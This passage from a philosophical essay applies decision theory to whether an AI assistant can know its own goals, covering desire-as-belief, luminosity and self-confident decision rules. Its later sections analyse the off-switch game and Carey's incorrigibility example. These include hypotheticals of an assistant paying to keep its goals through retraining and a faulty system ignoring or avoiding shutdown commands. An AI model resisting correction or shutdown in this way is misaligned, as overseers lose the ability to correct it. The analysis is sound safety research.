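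If Lewis is right, an agent with both preferences and something to learn can't always keep its desires matched to its beliefs about what would satisfy them. Bradley and Stefánsson note that this would be equally awkward for people who think value is subjective and people who think it is objective.

### Replies to Lewis

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance, which Lewis needs to derive independence. But this reply depends on the choice of scale. Someone who keeps the values of worlds fixed, as Schwarz prefers, accepts Invariance and still has to answer Lewis's argument.

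Bradley and List keep Invariance but separate facts from values. They treat each possible world as a pair made up of what is factually the case and what is good or bad. If the agent's credence in each pair is its credence in the facts multiplied by its credence in the values, then learning a fact never changes its beliefs about value. The thesis and Invariance can then both hold for purely factual propositions whose goodness is a purely evaluative matter. "A or A°" mixes fact and value, so Bradley and List find it unsurprising that learning it changes how the agent evaluates A.

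This separation is hard to accept if A° is about the agent's own desires. If an assistant finds a record of itself correcting a mistaken user, what it learns about its behaviour is also evidence about what it wants. A system that learns about its preferences by watching what it does cannot treat its behaviour and its preferences as independent. Bradley and List allow for correlations between A and A°, but they think Invariance is then no longer plausible.

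Hájek and Pettit challenge another part of the argument, Lewis's assumption that A° stays the same proposition while the agent's credences change. If "the concert is good" means "I approve of the concert", then the proposition it expresses depends on who says it and when. As the agent learns, A° could become a different proposition whose probability still matches the agent's desire for A.

Lewis thought that this reply was too easy. If an agent desires A to degree 0.5, it can probably find some proposition to which it gives a credence of 0.5, such as that a particular coin will land heads, but nobody would call that the proposition that A is good. Hájek and Pettit respond that some established theories of value give A° a content that depends on the agent in a principled way. "A satisfies my desires" is a clear example, since it is about whoever says it.

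Letting A° change makes self-reports harder to check, though. Lewis raised a similar difficulty about "if" sentences, asking how people could disagree about them or change their minds if their meaning varied with the speaker's credences. Suppose an assistant is 50 per cent sure on Monday that correcting users would satisfy its desires, and 67 per cent sure on Tuesday. If the proposition has changed, the assistant hasn't become more confident of anything, and no single fact can show which answer was closer to the truth.

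Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, accepts Invariance for the sake of argument and objects instead to Lewis's four cases, in which "the concert would satisfy me" is a separate fact with its own probability. According to Campbell, anyone who accepts the thesis must take the credence in A° to be the credence that something good happens given A. Supposing A a second time changes nothing, so independence holds automatically, and Campbell concludes that the four cases beg the question. Campbell acknowledges that Lewis could have used an argument from his earlier work on conditionals, that no proposition can have a probability that always matches a conditional probability in this way, but considers that result too controversial to rely on.

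Collins suggests that an agent supposing A is true should move the credence of each world where A is false to the most similar world where A is true, rather than discard the worlds where A is false. Collins calls this supposing, as opposed to updating on news, and proves that an agent who measures desirability this way can satisfy the thesis if goodness is all or nothing. A° is then the proposition that things would be good if A were true. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, argues that only this formulation of causal decision theory blocks Lewis's argument, and that it is objectionable for other reasons.

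### Ann and Bob

Even if one of these replies works, the simple thesis has a problem unrelated to updating. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that you are sailing with two good friends, Ann and Bob, when both fall overboard and will drown without help. You are almost certain that it would be good if Ann survived, and just as certain about Bob. You also think it would be about twice as desirable if both survived as if only one did. According to the thesis, your credence that it would be good if both survived should then be about twice your credence that it would be good if Ann survived. But your credence about Ann is already close to 1, and no credence can be higher than 1.

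A defender of the thesis could say that a rational person should be no more than 50 per cent sure that saving Ann would be good. With six friends in the water, the limit falls to one in six, so you could be no more confident that saving a particular friend would be good than that a die will land on six. The defender could instead deny that saving both Ann and Bob is much better than saving one of them. If you were 90 per cent sure that saving Ann would be good and 95 per cent sure about saving both, then saving both would be only slightly more desirable. But someone who had just pulled Ann out would still take considerable risks to save Bob.

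One might also object that "twice as desirable" has no meaning, since decision theorists can usually put the zero of the scale wherever they like. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the thesis itself sets the zero at what the agent is certain is bad. Suppose the zero is both friends drowning. Then saving both is twice as desirable as saving only Ann if you are indifferent between saving only Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither. They add that causal versions of the thesis, like the one Collins defends, fail in the same way.

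The example is at least as strong an objection if "good" means "satisfies my desires". You are as sure that saving Ann would satisfy a desire of yours as you could be that saving both would, but you want to save both much more. The problem also arises outside emergencies. Someone who has drunk tea every day for thirty years may be practically certain that they like it and still like it only mildly.

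### Degrees of satisfaction

The simple thesis fails in these cases because it makes goodness all or nothing. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person desires something as much as they expect it to be good, where goodness comes in degrees. If Gᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree i, then

*V(A) = Σ i × P(Gᵢ | A)*.

Bradley and Stefánsson show that this is Jeffrey's own formula with equally good worlds grouped together, which is why it fits decision theory. They also allow Gᵢ to mean that the agent's desires are satisfied to degree i. Suppose your desires would be satisfied to degree 1 if both friends survived, 0.5 if only one did, and 0 if neither did. You can be certain of all three figures, and your desire for both to survive can still be twice as strong as your desire for only one to.

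Learning A does not change the probability of Gᵢ given A. So if each Gᵢ, the set of worlds that are good to degree i, is fixed, V(A) cannot change either, and Invariance holds. This is a problem for anyone who rejects Invariance, and Bradley and Stefánsson therefore conclude that Gᵢ must change as the agent learns, much as Hájek and Pettit let A° change.

Broome's proposal still connects desire with belief, but it no longer equates the strength of a desire with confidence. An outcome that is certain to satisfy an agent's desires to degree 0.5 is exactly as desirable as one that is equally likely to satisfy them completely or not at all, even though the agent knows how satisfied it would be only in the first case.

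Collins considers a view that would restore the connection, on which an agent desires A to degree x just when it is certain that A is good to degree x. This works only for agents that are never unsure how good anything is. Suppose an agent thinks that A is equally likely to be good to degree 0.9 or 0.1. Its desire for A should be the average, 0.5, but the view then implies that the agent is certain that A is good to degree 0.5, which it is not. If goodness is the satisfaction of one's own desires, an agent that fits the view would always know exactly how well each thing would satisfy its desires.

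### Asking how strongly and how sure

The wording of a questionnaire can mix up strength and confidence even if nobody believes they are the same. Collins notes that "To what extent do you believe that a policy would harm the stock market?" can be read in three ways. Respondents could take the harm for granted and rate how large it would be, or they could rate how likely it is. They could also give an average of the possible amounts of harm, weighted by their probabilities.

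"To what extent do you prefer accuracy to approval?" is ambiguous in the same way. Let the strength of the preference be the gap between "accurate but unwelcome" and "wrong but welcome" on the earlier scale from 0 to 1. An assistant might answer "0.6" for any of these reasons:

| How the assistant reads the question | What it believes about itself |
|---|---|
| How strong is the preference? | It is certain that the gap is 0.6 |
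| How likely is it that there is such a preference? | It is 60% sure that it prefers accuracy at all |
| What is the expected strength? | It is 60% sure that the gap is 1 and 40% sure that it is 0 |

The assistants give identical answers but should respond differently to new evidence. Records of past choices that clearly showed a strong preference for accuracy would move the last assistant's answer towards 1, but would not change the answer of an assistant already certain that the gap is 0.6.

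Researchers who don't know which question the assistant answered will also score it wrongly. Suppose it answers 0.6, but its choices show a gap of 0.1, a slight preference for accuracy. If it meant that it was 60 per cent sure of preferring accuracy at all, it was right to lean that way, though somewhat hesitant. Researchers who read the answer as a strength would think it had exaggerated sixfold. If it meant that the gap was certainly 0.6, it did exaggerate sixfold, but researchers who read the answer as a probability would miss this and think the assistant was unsure of a preference it was certain it had.

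It is therefore better to ask about strength and confidence separately. Lotteries like the one over holiday destinations can measure strength by placing "accurate but unwelcome" and "wrong but welcome" on the scale, and the difference between them is the reported gap. The question about confidence should name a specific claim, because an assistant may be 99 per cent sure that it prefers accuracy at all but only 30 per cent sure that the gap is more than 0.5.

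The answers also need separate scores. Researchers can compare the reported strength with the strength that best fits the assistant's choices, and grade the stated probability by whether the claim it refers to is true. With a single combined score, they could not distinguish an assistant that misjudges its preferences but knows it might from one that judges them fairly well but is far too sure of its judgment.

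## Can an agent be certain of its own preferences?

Probability theory allows an agent to give credence 1 to "I prefer accuracy to approval". People are sometimes certain of things about themselves that turn out to be false, and a machine could be too. The harder question is whether an agent that has a preference can always tell that it does, so that its certainty would be justified. Some philosophers think it can, because they believe that having an attitude is not fully separate from judging that one has it.

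### Self-blindness

Sydney Shoemaker defended a view of this kind by asking what a person without self-knowledge would be like. In his example, described in notes from a seminar at MIT (2015), George is as intelligent and rational as anyone else but can learn about his own attitudes only in the way he learns about other people's. Shoemaker calls this condition self-blindness.

Shoemaker argues that George would behave exactly like someone who knows his own mind. George would not say "It's raining, but I don't believe it is", because he is rational enough to see that something is wrong with saying so. If someone asks whether he believes it is raining, he can work out that he should say yes if it is raining. Shoemaker therefore thinks it is absurd to say that George doesn't know his own mind. Shoemaker is tempted to say the same of desires, so that a creature that seems in every way to know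 what it wants does know.

One objection in the seminar notes is that George has only the evidence about himself that anyone else could have. If he still seems as aware of his mind as a normal person is, perhaps normal self-knowledge needs no special access either. *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (2003) argues similarly that Shoemaker conflates knowing one's own mind with being introspectively aware of it, since George could have the knowledge without the awareness.

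Parrott (2017) argues in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge* that even if self-blindness is impossible, a person's attitudes could be wholly distinct from their beliefs about those attitudes. If he is right, rational people might usually know what they want, but nothing would guarantee that they are right about any particular want.

### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran observes that someone who wants to know whether they believe it will rain usually thinks about the weather, not about themselves. He calls the question about the belief transparent to the question about the weather. On his view, people can speak with authority about their beliefs because they form them by making up their minds. In the same way, someone could answer "Do I want to go to the concert?" by deciding whether the concert is worth going to.

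This works less well for desires, since people can decide that something isn't worth having and still want it. Webber (2016) objects that Moran's account can cover desires only if people already have some other way of knowing what they desire. Isaacs and Levinstein (*Decision Theory without Luminosity*, *Mind*, 2024) describe people who think they want to lose weight more than they want a snack, and are surprised to find themselves eating another cookie.

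Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. But the gambler also knows his own history, and in light of it his resolution is just one psychological fact about him, which may or may not be strong enough to keep him from gambling. So he can be sure what he has decided without being sure what he will do, and an agent would likewise need more than a firm decision to be certain of a goal about its own behaviour.

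### Objectives in readable code

Some machines seem able to learn their own goals more easily, by looking them up. A simple chess program scores each position with a formula and chooses the move that leads to the best score it can find. If the program could read its own source code, it would have excellent evidence of its goal. It might still have the wrong version of the file or misread the right one, but its designers could make these risks very small. They could also just set its credence in "this is my formula" to 1.

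Even then, the program might not know which of two positions it prefers until it calculated their scores. An agent can therefore be certain of its general objective but uncertain about particular preferences.

A system can identify its goal by looking up its objective only if it uses that objective to calculate which actions to take. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it, and the code contains an explicit reward. Isaacs and Levinstein cite such systems as artificial agents that may represent their expected rewards and probabilities as actual numbers. But for an agent like the one trained to collect a coin, that code would contain only the training signal, not the goal the agent had learned.

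### A preference that changes slowly

Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that almost no conditions are luminous, meaning that whenever someone is in one, they are in a position to know that they are. The exceptions are trivial conditions, such as ones that everybody is always in. His example is someone who feels cold at dawn and warms up very slowly until noon. *Uncertain preferences in rational decision* (2020) points out that the argument also applies to preferences that change gradually.

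Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and over ten years comes to prefer coffee, by changes too small to notice from one day to the next. Every day they consider as carefully as they can which they prefer. Four claims about this person can't all be true:

- *Start:* on the first day, they prefer tea.
- *Luminosity:* on any day when they prefer tea, they know that they do.
- *Margin for error:* if they know on one day that they prefer tea, they still prefer tea on the next.
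- *End:* on the last day, they no longer prefer tea.

They prefer tea on the first day, so by luminosity they know that they do. By the margin for error, they then also prefer tea on the second day. Luminosity implies that they know this too, so they prefer tea on the third day. Repeating these steps a few thousand times leads to the conclusion that they prefer tea on the last day, which is false. The example stipulates their preferences on the first and last days, so either luminosity or the margin for error must be false, and Williamson rejects luminosity.

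He keeps the margin for error because he thinks people don't know something if they could easily have been wrong about it. Berker's *Luminosity Regained* gives the example of someone who decides out of pessimism that their lottery ticket will lose. They may be right, but they don't know it, because the balls could easily have bounced differently. The day after the tea drinker last prefers tea, almost everything is the same, but "I prefer tea" is false. If they could easily still believe it then, they were partly lucky to be right the day before.

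Berker replies that the belief might stop on the same day as the preference. It would have to if believing that one prefers tea were part of preferring it, as a follower of Shoemaker might say. The person would then never have a false belief about their preference, and Williamson would be assuming that such views are wrong.

Williamson answers by considering how confident the person is. Suppose that believing something requires a confidence of at least 0.8. On the last day the person prefers tea, their confidence that they prefer it is 0.801, and on the next day it is 0.799. They no longer believe that they prefer tea, so they avoid a false belief, but they are almost as confident of it as they were when it was true. Williamson concludes that their confidence on the earlier day was not reliable enough for knowledge.

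Berker thinks this demands too much of reliability. A warning light that turns red when a room gets too hot can't change colour instantaneously at the exact temperature, yet people could still rightly rely on it. *Are We Luminous?* (Srinivasan, 2013) defends Williamson with the example of Mirra, who sees a row of real barns with a row of fake ones behind it. Mirra believes something when she is at least 70 per cent confident of it. She is 70 per cent confident that the front row is made up of real barns and 69 per cent confident that the back row is, so she believes this only of the front row. Her belief is true, but it seems odd to say that she knows the front row is real.

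The argument also depends on the kind of creature. Srinivasan points out that people tend to believe the same things in very similar situations. Someone who thinks a jar of 1,000 marbles contains a lot of marbles would be inclined to think the same of a jar of 999. A creature whose confidence jumped from very low to very high exactly at the boundary could always know which side it was on. Srinivasan doubts that people are like this, and Berker agrees that physical systems rarely make such jumps.

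Even if Williamson is right, he has shown only that people can't always know their preferences when those preferences are close to changing. The tea drinker may know on the first day that they prefer tea. But claims about how strong a preference is have their own boundaries. An assistant that strongly prefers accuracy may be far from preferring approval and still be very close to the boundary for "the gap is more than 0.5". Isaacs and Levinstein similarly argue that nobody can feel the difference between credences of 0.523924357 and 0.523924358.

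They also report that Williamson extends his argument from knowledge to probability. On this version, for any non-trivial condition, a person can be in it while its probability on their evidence is below 1. An agent can still have credence 1 that it is in the condition, but its evidence won't always support that credence.

### Jane's bets

An agent that is unsure of its own mind can lose money in a way that an agent unsure of the weather can't. Isaacs and Levinstein imagine that Jane has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if it stays dry and costs her $1 if it rains. She expects to gain 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, so she accepts. It rains and she loses $1, but the bet was reasonable and she was unlucky.

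Now suppose that Jane is also unsure what her credence in rain is, and assigns a probability of 0.5 to it being 0.5. Someone offers her a bet that wins her $2 if her credence is not 0.5 and loses her $1 if it is. She again expects to gain $0.50. But her credence is 0.5, so she loses in any world where she has the beliefs that led her to accept the bet.

Isaacs and Levinstein think a rational agent would never make such a choice. They call an agent's credences, utilities and available options its decision situation. Their principle, Anti-Futility, forbids choosing an option that must turn out worse than the alternative, given the agent's actual decision situation. An agent that follows ordinary expected utility theory violates this principle whenever it is uncertain about itself and someone offers it the right bet about itself.

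A better-designed pair of bets costs Jane money whatever her credence is. Suppose her credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she considers these equally likely. The table shows the probability she assigns to each combination of credence and weather.

| Possibility | If her credence in rain is in fact 0.6 | If it is in fact 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, and her credence is 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Rain, and her credence is 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
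| Dry, and her credence is 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Dry, and her credence is 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Someone offers her two bets, each costing 25 cents and paying $1 if it wins. The "rain and low" bet wins if it rains and her credence is 0.4. The "dry and high" bet wins if it stays dry and her credence is 0.6.

If her credence is in fact 0.6, she gives "rain and low" a probability of 0.3. The bet seems worth 30 cents to her, so she buys it, but it can pay only if her credence is 0.4. She declines "dry and high", which seems worth only 20 cents. If her credence is 0.4, she buys "dry and high" and declines "rain and low", and the bet she buys also can't win. So she loses 25 cents in all four cases, although she is offered the same two bets in each case and her probabilities are coherent.

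The trick works because Jane doesn't defer to her own opinions. When her credence in rain is 0.4, she thinks rain would still be only 40 per cent likely even if her credence were really 0.6. Isaacs and Levinstein say that such agents don't trust themselves, but they don't think this is always a mistake. Someone who can't tell what their credences are may have no more reason to trust them than a stranger's.

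### Acting on the mind one actually has

Their solution is to change the decision rule. Let D be the proposition that the agent's credences, utilities and options are what they actually are. Ordinary theory weighs each possible world by its probability, while Isaacs and Levinstein weigh it by its probability given D. In the simple case where the agent's choice is independent of which world is actual, the agent should choose the option *a* with the highest value of

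*Σ U(a, w) × P(w | D)*,

where U(a, w) is the utility of choosing *a* in world *w*. They call a theory with this change self-confident.

If Jane's credence in rain is in fact 0.6, under the rule she sets aside the worlds where it is 0.4. "Rain and low" is then worth nothing, while "dry and high" has a probability of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 and is worth 40 cents. So she buys "dry and high", which wins if it stays dry. If her credence is 0.4, she buys "rain and low", which wins if it rains. In both cases she buys the bet she would ordinarily have declined, and she can win it.

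Jane can remain evenly split about what her credence is, because the rule uses the credence she actually has. She can also see in advance that the rule is a good one. Whichever credence she has, her expected gain is 5 cents from the bet she would ordinarily buy and 25 cents from following the self-confident rule. This is an instance of a theorem by I. J. Good, which is usually taken to show that free information never hurts a decision maker on average. The theorem can fail when the choice itself affects the outcome or is evidence about it. In those cases, Isaacs and Levinstein rely on the argument that credences conditional on a truth are more accurate, and so should be better to act on.

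They compare this to building a robot servant called Hal. Its designer can't make Hal certain of its own credences, utilities and options but can give it any decision rule. The designer should choose the self-confident rule, which gives Hal the benefits of self-knowledge even though Hal lacks that knowledge. They argue that if the rule is good for Hal, it is good for people too.

The self-confident version of causal decision theory can occasionally make decisions easier. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He is confident that he isn't one, but also that only a psychopath would press it, and he isn't sure whether he would prefer a world without psychopaths. If he would, he is probably a psychopath himself, and pressing would probably kill him. If he wouldn't, he has no reason to press. Under this theory, Paul can conclude that he shouldn't press the button without working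 out what he prefers.

The obvious objection is that a self-confident agent may not understand its own choices. For a nickel, it would bet its life on a correct description of its own decision situation. It would win, but it might expect to die and have no idea why it had accepted the bet. Decision theory is supposed to guide agents, and the philosopher Frank Jackson argued that a guide to action has to be present to the agent's mind in some way.

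Isaacs and Levinstein reply that ordinary decision theory has already lost this advantage. Someone may be confident that it will rain but have no idea how confident they are, so ordinary theory may tell them to bet on rain because of a credence they can't identify. The comparison is not quite fair, though. That person can at least say they bet because they think it will rain, whereas the agent that bets its life for a nickel acts against every reason it could give.

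*Uncertain preferences in rational decision* proposes a rule whose results are easier for the agent itself to understand. The agent assigns a probability to each set of preferences it might have, works out the expected value of each option under each set, and averages the results, weighted by probability. For example, Katherine is unsure whether she wants another child. If she probably has a slight preference for having one, but might have a strong preference against it, the average may favour not having one. The rule wouldn't help Jane, who knows what she wants from a bet but loses because she is unsure of her credences.

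### A trained neural network

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose results depend on billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights in small steps. Engineers write the code that runs and trains the network, but none of that code states the trained network's goal. Even if the network could read all its weights, it might still not know whether it aims at accuracy or approval. It therefore can't become certain of its goal the way a chess program can, by finding it written in its code.

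Shoemaker's argument depends on facts about people that may not hold for a neural network. George avoids saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it is" because he is rational, but a language model might avoid saying it because such sentences are rare in the human writing it learned from. So if the model talks like someone who knows their own mind, this is much weaker evidence that it does than it would be for George.

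Moran's account applies only to an agent whose conclusions settle what it wants. A model can consider whether accuracy is better than approval, conclude that it is, and report this as its preference. But training can teach the conclusion and the behaviour separately, so experiments are needed to test whether the model acts on its conclusion when a user is wrong.

Williamson's argument carries over more easily, with an assumption about engineering in place of the one about human psychology. Suppose that 10,000 small training updates turn a network that aims at accuracy into one that aims at approval. If each update changes the network's confidence about its goal only slightly, the network can't know which goal it has when it is close to the point where the goal changes. Its stated answer can still switch abruptly from "accuracy" to "approval" when the second word becomes slightly more probable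 than the first. But this would give the network knowledge only if the answer reliably switched at the same update as the goal, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure that.

Lack of evidence is a more serious problem for a real network. If its training was ambiguous between accuracy and approval, the network may have no good reason to believe it has one goal rather than the other, even if it is far from the boundary between them. That is enough to explain why it should be unsure, without Williamson's argument.

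Jane's losses depend only on arithmetic, so any system that maximises expected utility and is unsure of its own credences in the same way would also lose. The remedy is harder to transfer to a trained network. Hal's designer can install a decision rule, but a trained network may have no separate parts for its credences, utilities and options, and so no place to put one. Training might still produce something similar. If it rewarded a network for winning bets about its own goals, the network could learn to bet correctly without forming an accurate belief about those goals, because the same weights produce both its goals and its bets.

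Such a network might bet at any odds that it aims at accuracy while having a credence of only 0.8 that it does. Many decision theorists define credences by the choices they explain, and on the usual definitions an agent that accepts a bet at any odds must be certain of winning. Isaacs and Levinstein consider a version of this problem and answer that those definitions assume the ordinary theory is correct. They show how to represent a self-confident agent by treating its comparative confidence separately from its preferences. Researchers couldn't tell from such a network's bets alone how sure it was of its goals, and the same difficulty could affect reports it is scored on.

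## What can a system that is certain of its goals no longer do?

An assistant that aims at accuracy may lose very little by being certain that it does. Certainty becomes a problem when the assistant is wrong about its goal, or when its users need to know how likely it is to be wrong.

### Learning that it is wrong

In the example at the start, the assistant agrees with a mistaken user in two out of ten conversations if it aims at accuracy and in eight out of ten if it aims at approval. A record of it agreeing is therefore four times as likely if it aims at approval. Five such records from independent conversations are 4⁵, or roughly 1,000, times as likely.

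Bayes' rule multiplies the assistant's starting odds by the odds from the evidence. If its credence in accuracy is 0.99, it starts with odds of 99 to 1. Evidence that favors inaccuracy by 1,000 to 1 changes those odds to 99 to 1,000, so its new credence is 99/1,099, or about 0.09.

| Credence in accuracy before the evidence | Credence after it |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.004 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 |
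| 0.9999 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 |

An assistant at 0.9999 is slow to change its estimate, but five more records would lower it to about 0.01. An assistant at 1 gives the rival goal a probability of zero, and the records can't raise it because zero multiplied by any number is zero. If the records were strictly impossible for a system that aims at accuracy, Bayes' rule would give the assistant at 1 no answer, because it would require dividing zero by zero.

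The certain assistant can take the records into account, but it has to explain them without doubting that it aims at accuracy. Suppose it starts with a credence of 0.01 that someone has altered them to show agreement. If they are genuine, an assistant that aims at accuracy had only a 0.2⁵ chance, about 0.0003, of agreeing all five times. So the certain assistant becomes 97 per cent sure that someone altered the records. An assistant that started with a credence of 0.99 that it aims at accuracy would also suspect alteration, but that credence would still fall to about 0.75, and to about 0.09 if it then learned that the records were genuine. Given the same news, the certain assistant would conclude that something very unlikely had happened.

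Perhaps the problem is the usual form of Bayes' rule, which assumes that the agent becomes certain of its evidence. Jeffrey argues in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that much of our learning isn't like this. In his example, borrowed from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, someone about to hear a recording of Shakespeare knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. As soon as they hear the voice, their credence that it is Gielgud rises from about 0.5 to about 0.9. They can't describe what they heard in a sentence they fully believe, so they can't apply the usual form of Bayes' rule.

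Jeffrey's own rule needs only the new credences. If *p* stands for the old credences and *q* for the new ones, then

*q(H) = Σ q(E) × p(H | E)*,

where the sum runs over the alternatives E whose probabilities the experience changed. The rule is correct when the experience leaves the probability of H given each alternative as it was. For example, an assistant that begins at 0.5 might find a damaged record and be 90 per cent sure that it shows a correction. A correction would put its credence in accuracy at 0.8 and an agreement would put it at 0.2, so its new credence is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. It has learned something about its goal without becoming certain of anything.

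But this rule can't undo certainty either. If the assistant gives accuracy a credence of 1, it also does so given each alternative, so the average is also 1. Its designers could reset the credence, or further training could lower it, but the change wouldn't come from the assistant learning something by its own rules.

A system also can't learn about a goal it has no way to represent. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a system that modifies itself to score well on a narrow measure and discards concepts that seem redundant, such as deception or consent. When people correct it about deception, it treats the corrections as noise or isolated exceptions. This is a theoretical possibility that the paper doesn't claim to have shown in deployed systems. Losing a concept in this way resembles becoming certain in Bolker's version of decision theory, which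 means removing every other possibility.

### Preferring to have other preferences

If an assistant is certain that it prefers accuracy to approval and that it prefers short answers to long ones, then by the earlier proof these two propositions about its preferences are equally desirable to it. It may care far more about accuracy than about length, but it can't prefer having one preference to having the other.

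People have preferences about their own preferences, which philosophers call second-order preferences. Jeffrey's *Frameworks for preference* (1974) treats the agent as part of nature, and his theory allows for second-order preferences because the agent can rank "I prefer smoking to abstaining" like any other proposition.

Jeffrey's paper *Preference among Preferences* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 1974) follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in considering people who don't want the preferences they have. An unwilling addict, for instance, prefers smoking to abstaining but wishes they preferred abstaining.

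Suppose the addict expects life to be worth −10 if she prefers smoking and +10 if she prefers abstaining. If she is 90 per cent sure that she prefers smoking, she expects −8 overall. When we shift the scale so that the tautology has desirability 0, "I prefer smoking" has a desirability of −2 and "I prefer abstaining" has one of +18, so she prefers the second. If she becomes certain that she prefers smoking, the desirability of "I prefer smoking" rises to 0, and that of "I prefer abstaining" is undefined. So in Jeffrey's theory she can prefer to be without her craving only while she has some doubt that she has it. That is hard to accept, because the addicts who most want to be rid of a craving are often the surest of having it.

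One way out is to compare the addict's life with how it would have been without the craving, using the counterfactual supposition that Joyce's theory allows. Another comes from *Preference over preferences*, a paper in economic theory, which defines preferring a preference as preferring to behave as if one held it. The addict can be certain that she prefers smoking and still not know whether she will behave like someone who doesn't, so she can want to behave that way.

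A smoker can be sure that she prefers smoking today, be unsure what she will prefer next year, and hope that she will prefer abstaining. An assistant that is certain of its present goal can likewise care a great deal about whether further training will change it. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.9 to keeping its goal, and values keeping it at +10 and losing it at −10. Its expected value is then 8. A guarantee against the change would raise this to 10, so the assistant would give up as much as 2 to get one.

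Whether a system should resist a change to its goals depends on the kind of change. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish preferences that change because someone learns something from preferences that change fundamentally. Someone might want to write a philosophy book to fill a gap in the literature, and want it more after learning how large the gap is. A child who wanted to be a firefighter and now prefers to be a tax accountant may simply have come to want something different. An assistant that aims at accuracy should welcome learning that short answers contain fewer errors, even if this makes it prefer shorter answers. It has more reason to avoid a change that would make it stop caring about errors.

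But even a fundamental change can be worth making. *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (MacIntosh, 1992) discusses cases in which an agent's preferences affect how others treat it. Suppose a hospital will use an assistant only if it cares more about patients' comfort than about accuracy. An assistant that puts accuracy first might expect that, even after changing its priorities, it would give more accurate answers there than whatever the hospital would use instead. Its concern for accuracy would then give it a reason to stop putting accuracy first.

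According to *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011), second-order preferences are relevant to what someone should do only when an action would change or maintain their first-order preferences. If that is right, the loss is mostly theoretical, because those actions affect future goals, which the system is still uncertain about. But it could still mislead researchers who use a questionnaire to ask an assistant whether it would rather have a different goal. An assistant that was certain of its goal could answer "no preference", and the researchers could wrongly conclude that it didn't care which goal it had.

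### The off-switch game

Information is useful to a decision maker only if it could change what they do. No message can lower a credence of 1, so an assistant that is certain of its goal has no reason to check its records to find out what the goal is. Information about anything else, such as whether 18 − 12 is 5, may still be useful to it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-known model of why doubt about goals might make a machine safer. In this game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. It can act without asking, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it doesn't know U.

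A perfectly rational human allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Deferring therefore gives the robot U or 0, whichever is higher. Without deferring, it has to choose between acting and switching itself off on the basis of what it expects. The gain from deferring is

*E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)*,

where E stands for the expected value. Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human prevents the bad outcome, so the gain is 4. At 0.9 the gain is 1, and at 0.99 it is 0.1. If the robot is certain that U is +10, acting and deferring are both worth 10 and the gain is zero.

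Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human the gain is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The result depends on the human's choice carrying information about U. If the human pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing about U from it and would have no reason to leave the switch working.

A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring to a human who never errs, and it loses something as soon as the human can make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 6 − 10e in the example, which is better than acting as long as e is below 0.4. With these payoffs, a robot that leans towards acting should defer if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 99 per cent sure should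 defer only to a human who errs less than 1 per cent of the time, and a robot that is certain should never defer to a human who errs at all.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the last point in general, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result in a model where random noise affects how the human compares the options. The result is sometimes acceptable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to give the toddler an off switch. The danger is a robot that is certain of the wrong goals and denies competent adults an off switch too.

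In the off-switch game, the robot is unsure what the human wants, not what its own goal is. It can be certain that its goal is to do what is best for the human and still gain from deferring, because that goal leaves open what is best. Conversely, an assistant might know exactly what its designers intended, not care about it, and be unsure whether its own goal is accuracy or approval. The game's argument for deferring doesn't apply to this assistant, though it might consult its designers if they knew something about its goals that it didn't.

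The argument that a system should be uncertain of its goals works only if the system's goal refers to what people want and the system is unsure what that is. An assistant certain that its goal is accuracy, whatever anyone wants, would gain nothing from learning that its designers would prefer it to be kind.

### Objections to the off-switch game

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a system can have the right kind of doubt and still be certain of something false. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the approach to learning human preferences that the off-switch game belongs to.) In Carey's example, a system can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and the system is uncertain which. But there is a 10 per cent chance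 that a programmer has made a sign error. If so, the system calculates the value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54, and takes the risky action whatever the human says.

A faulty system does this when θ is 1. That happens in 5 per cent of games, and the human loses 50 each time. This lowers the average by 2.5, while all the other games together can add at most 1.9, so the human loses overall. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty system has no reason to obey it. If the designers instead hard-code the system to shut down on command, the human can ask for the safe action and switch off any system that disobeys. This is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But a faulty system may then try to avoid situations in which the human can give the command.

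Carey considers rewarding the system for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, the system shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward only matches what the system would have gained by continuing, the system accepts shutdown when avoiding the switch would leave it slightly worse off, and avoids the switch when doing so would leave it slightly better off.

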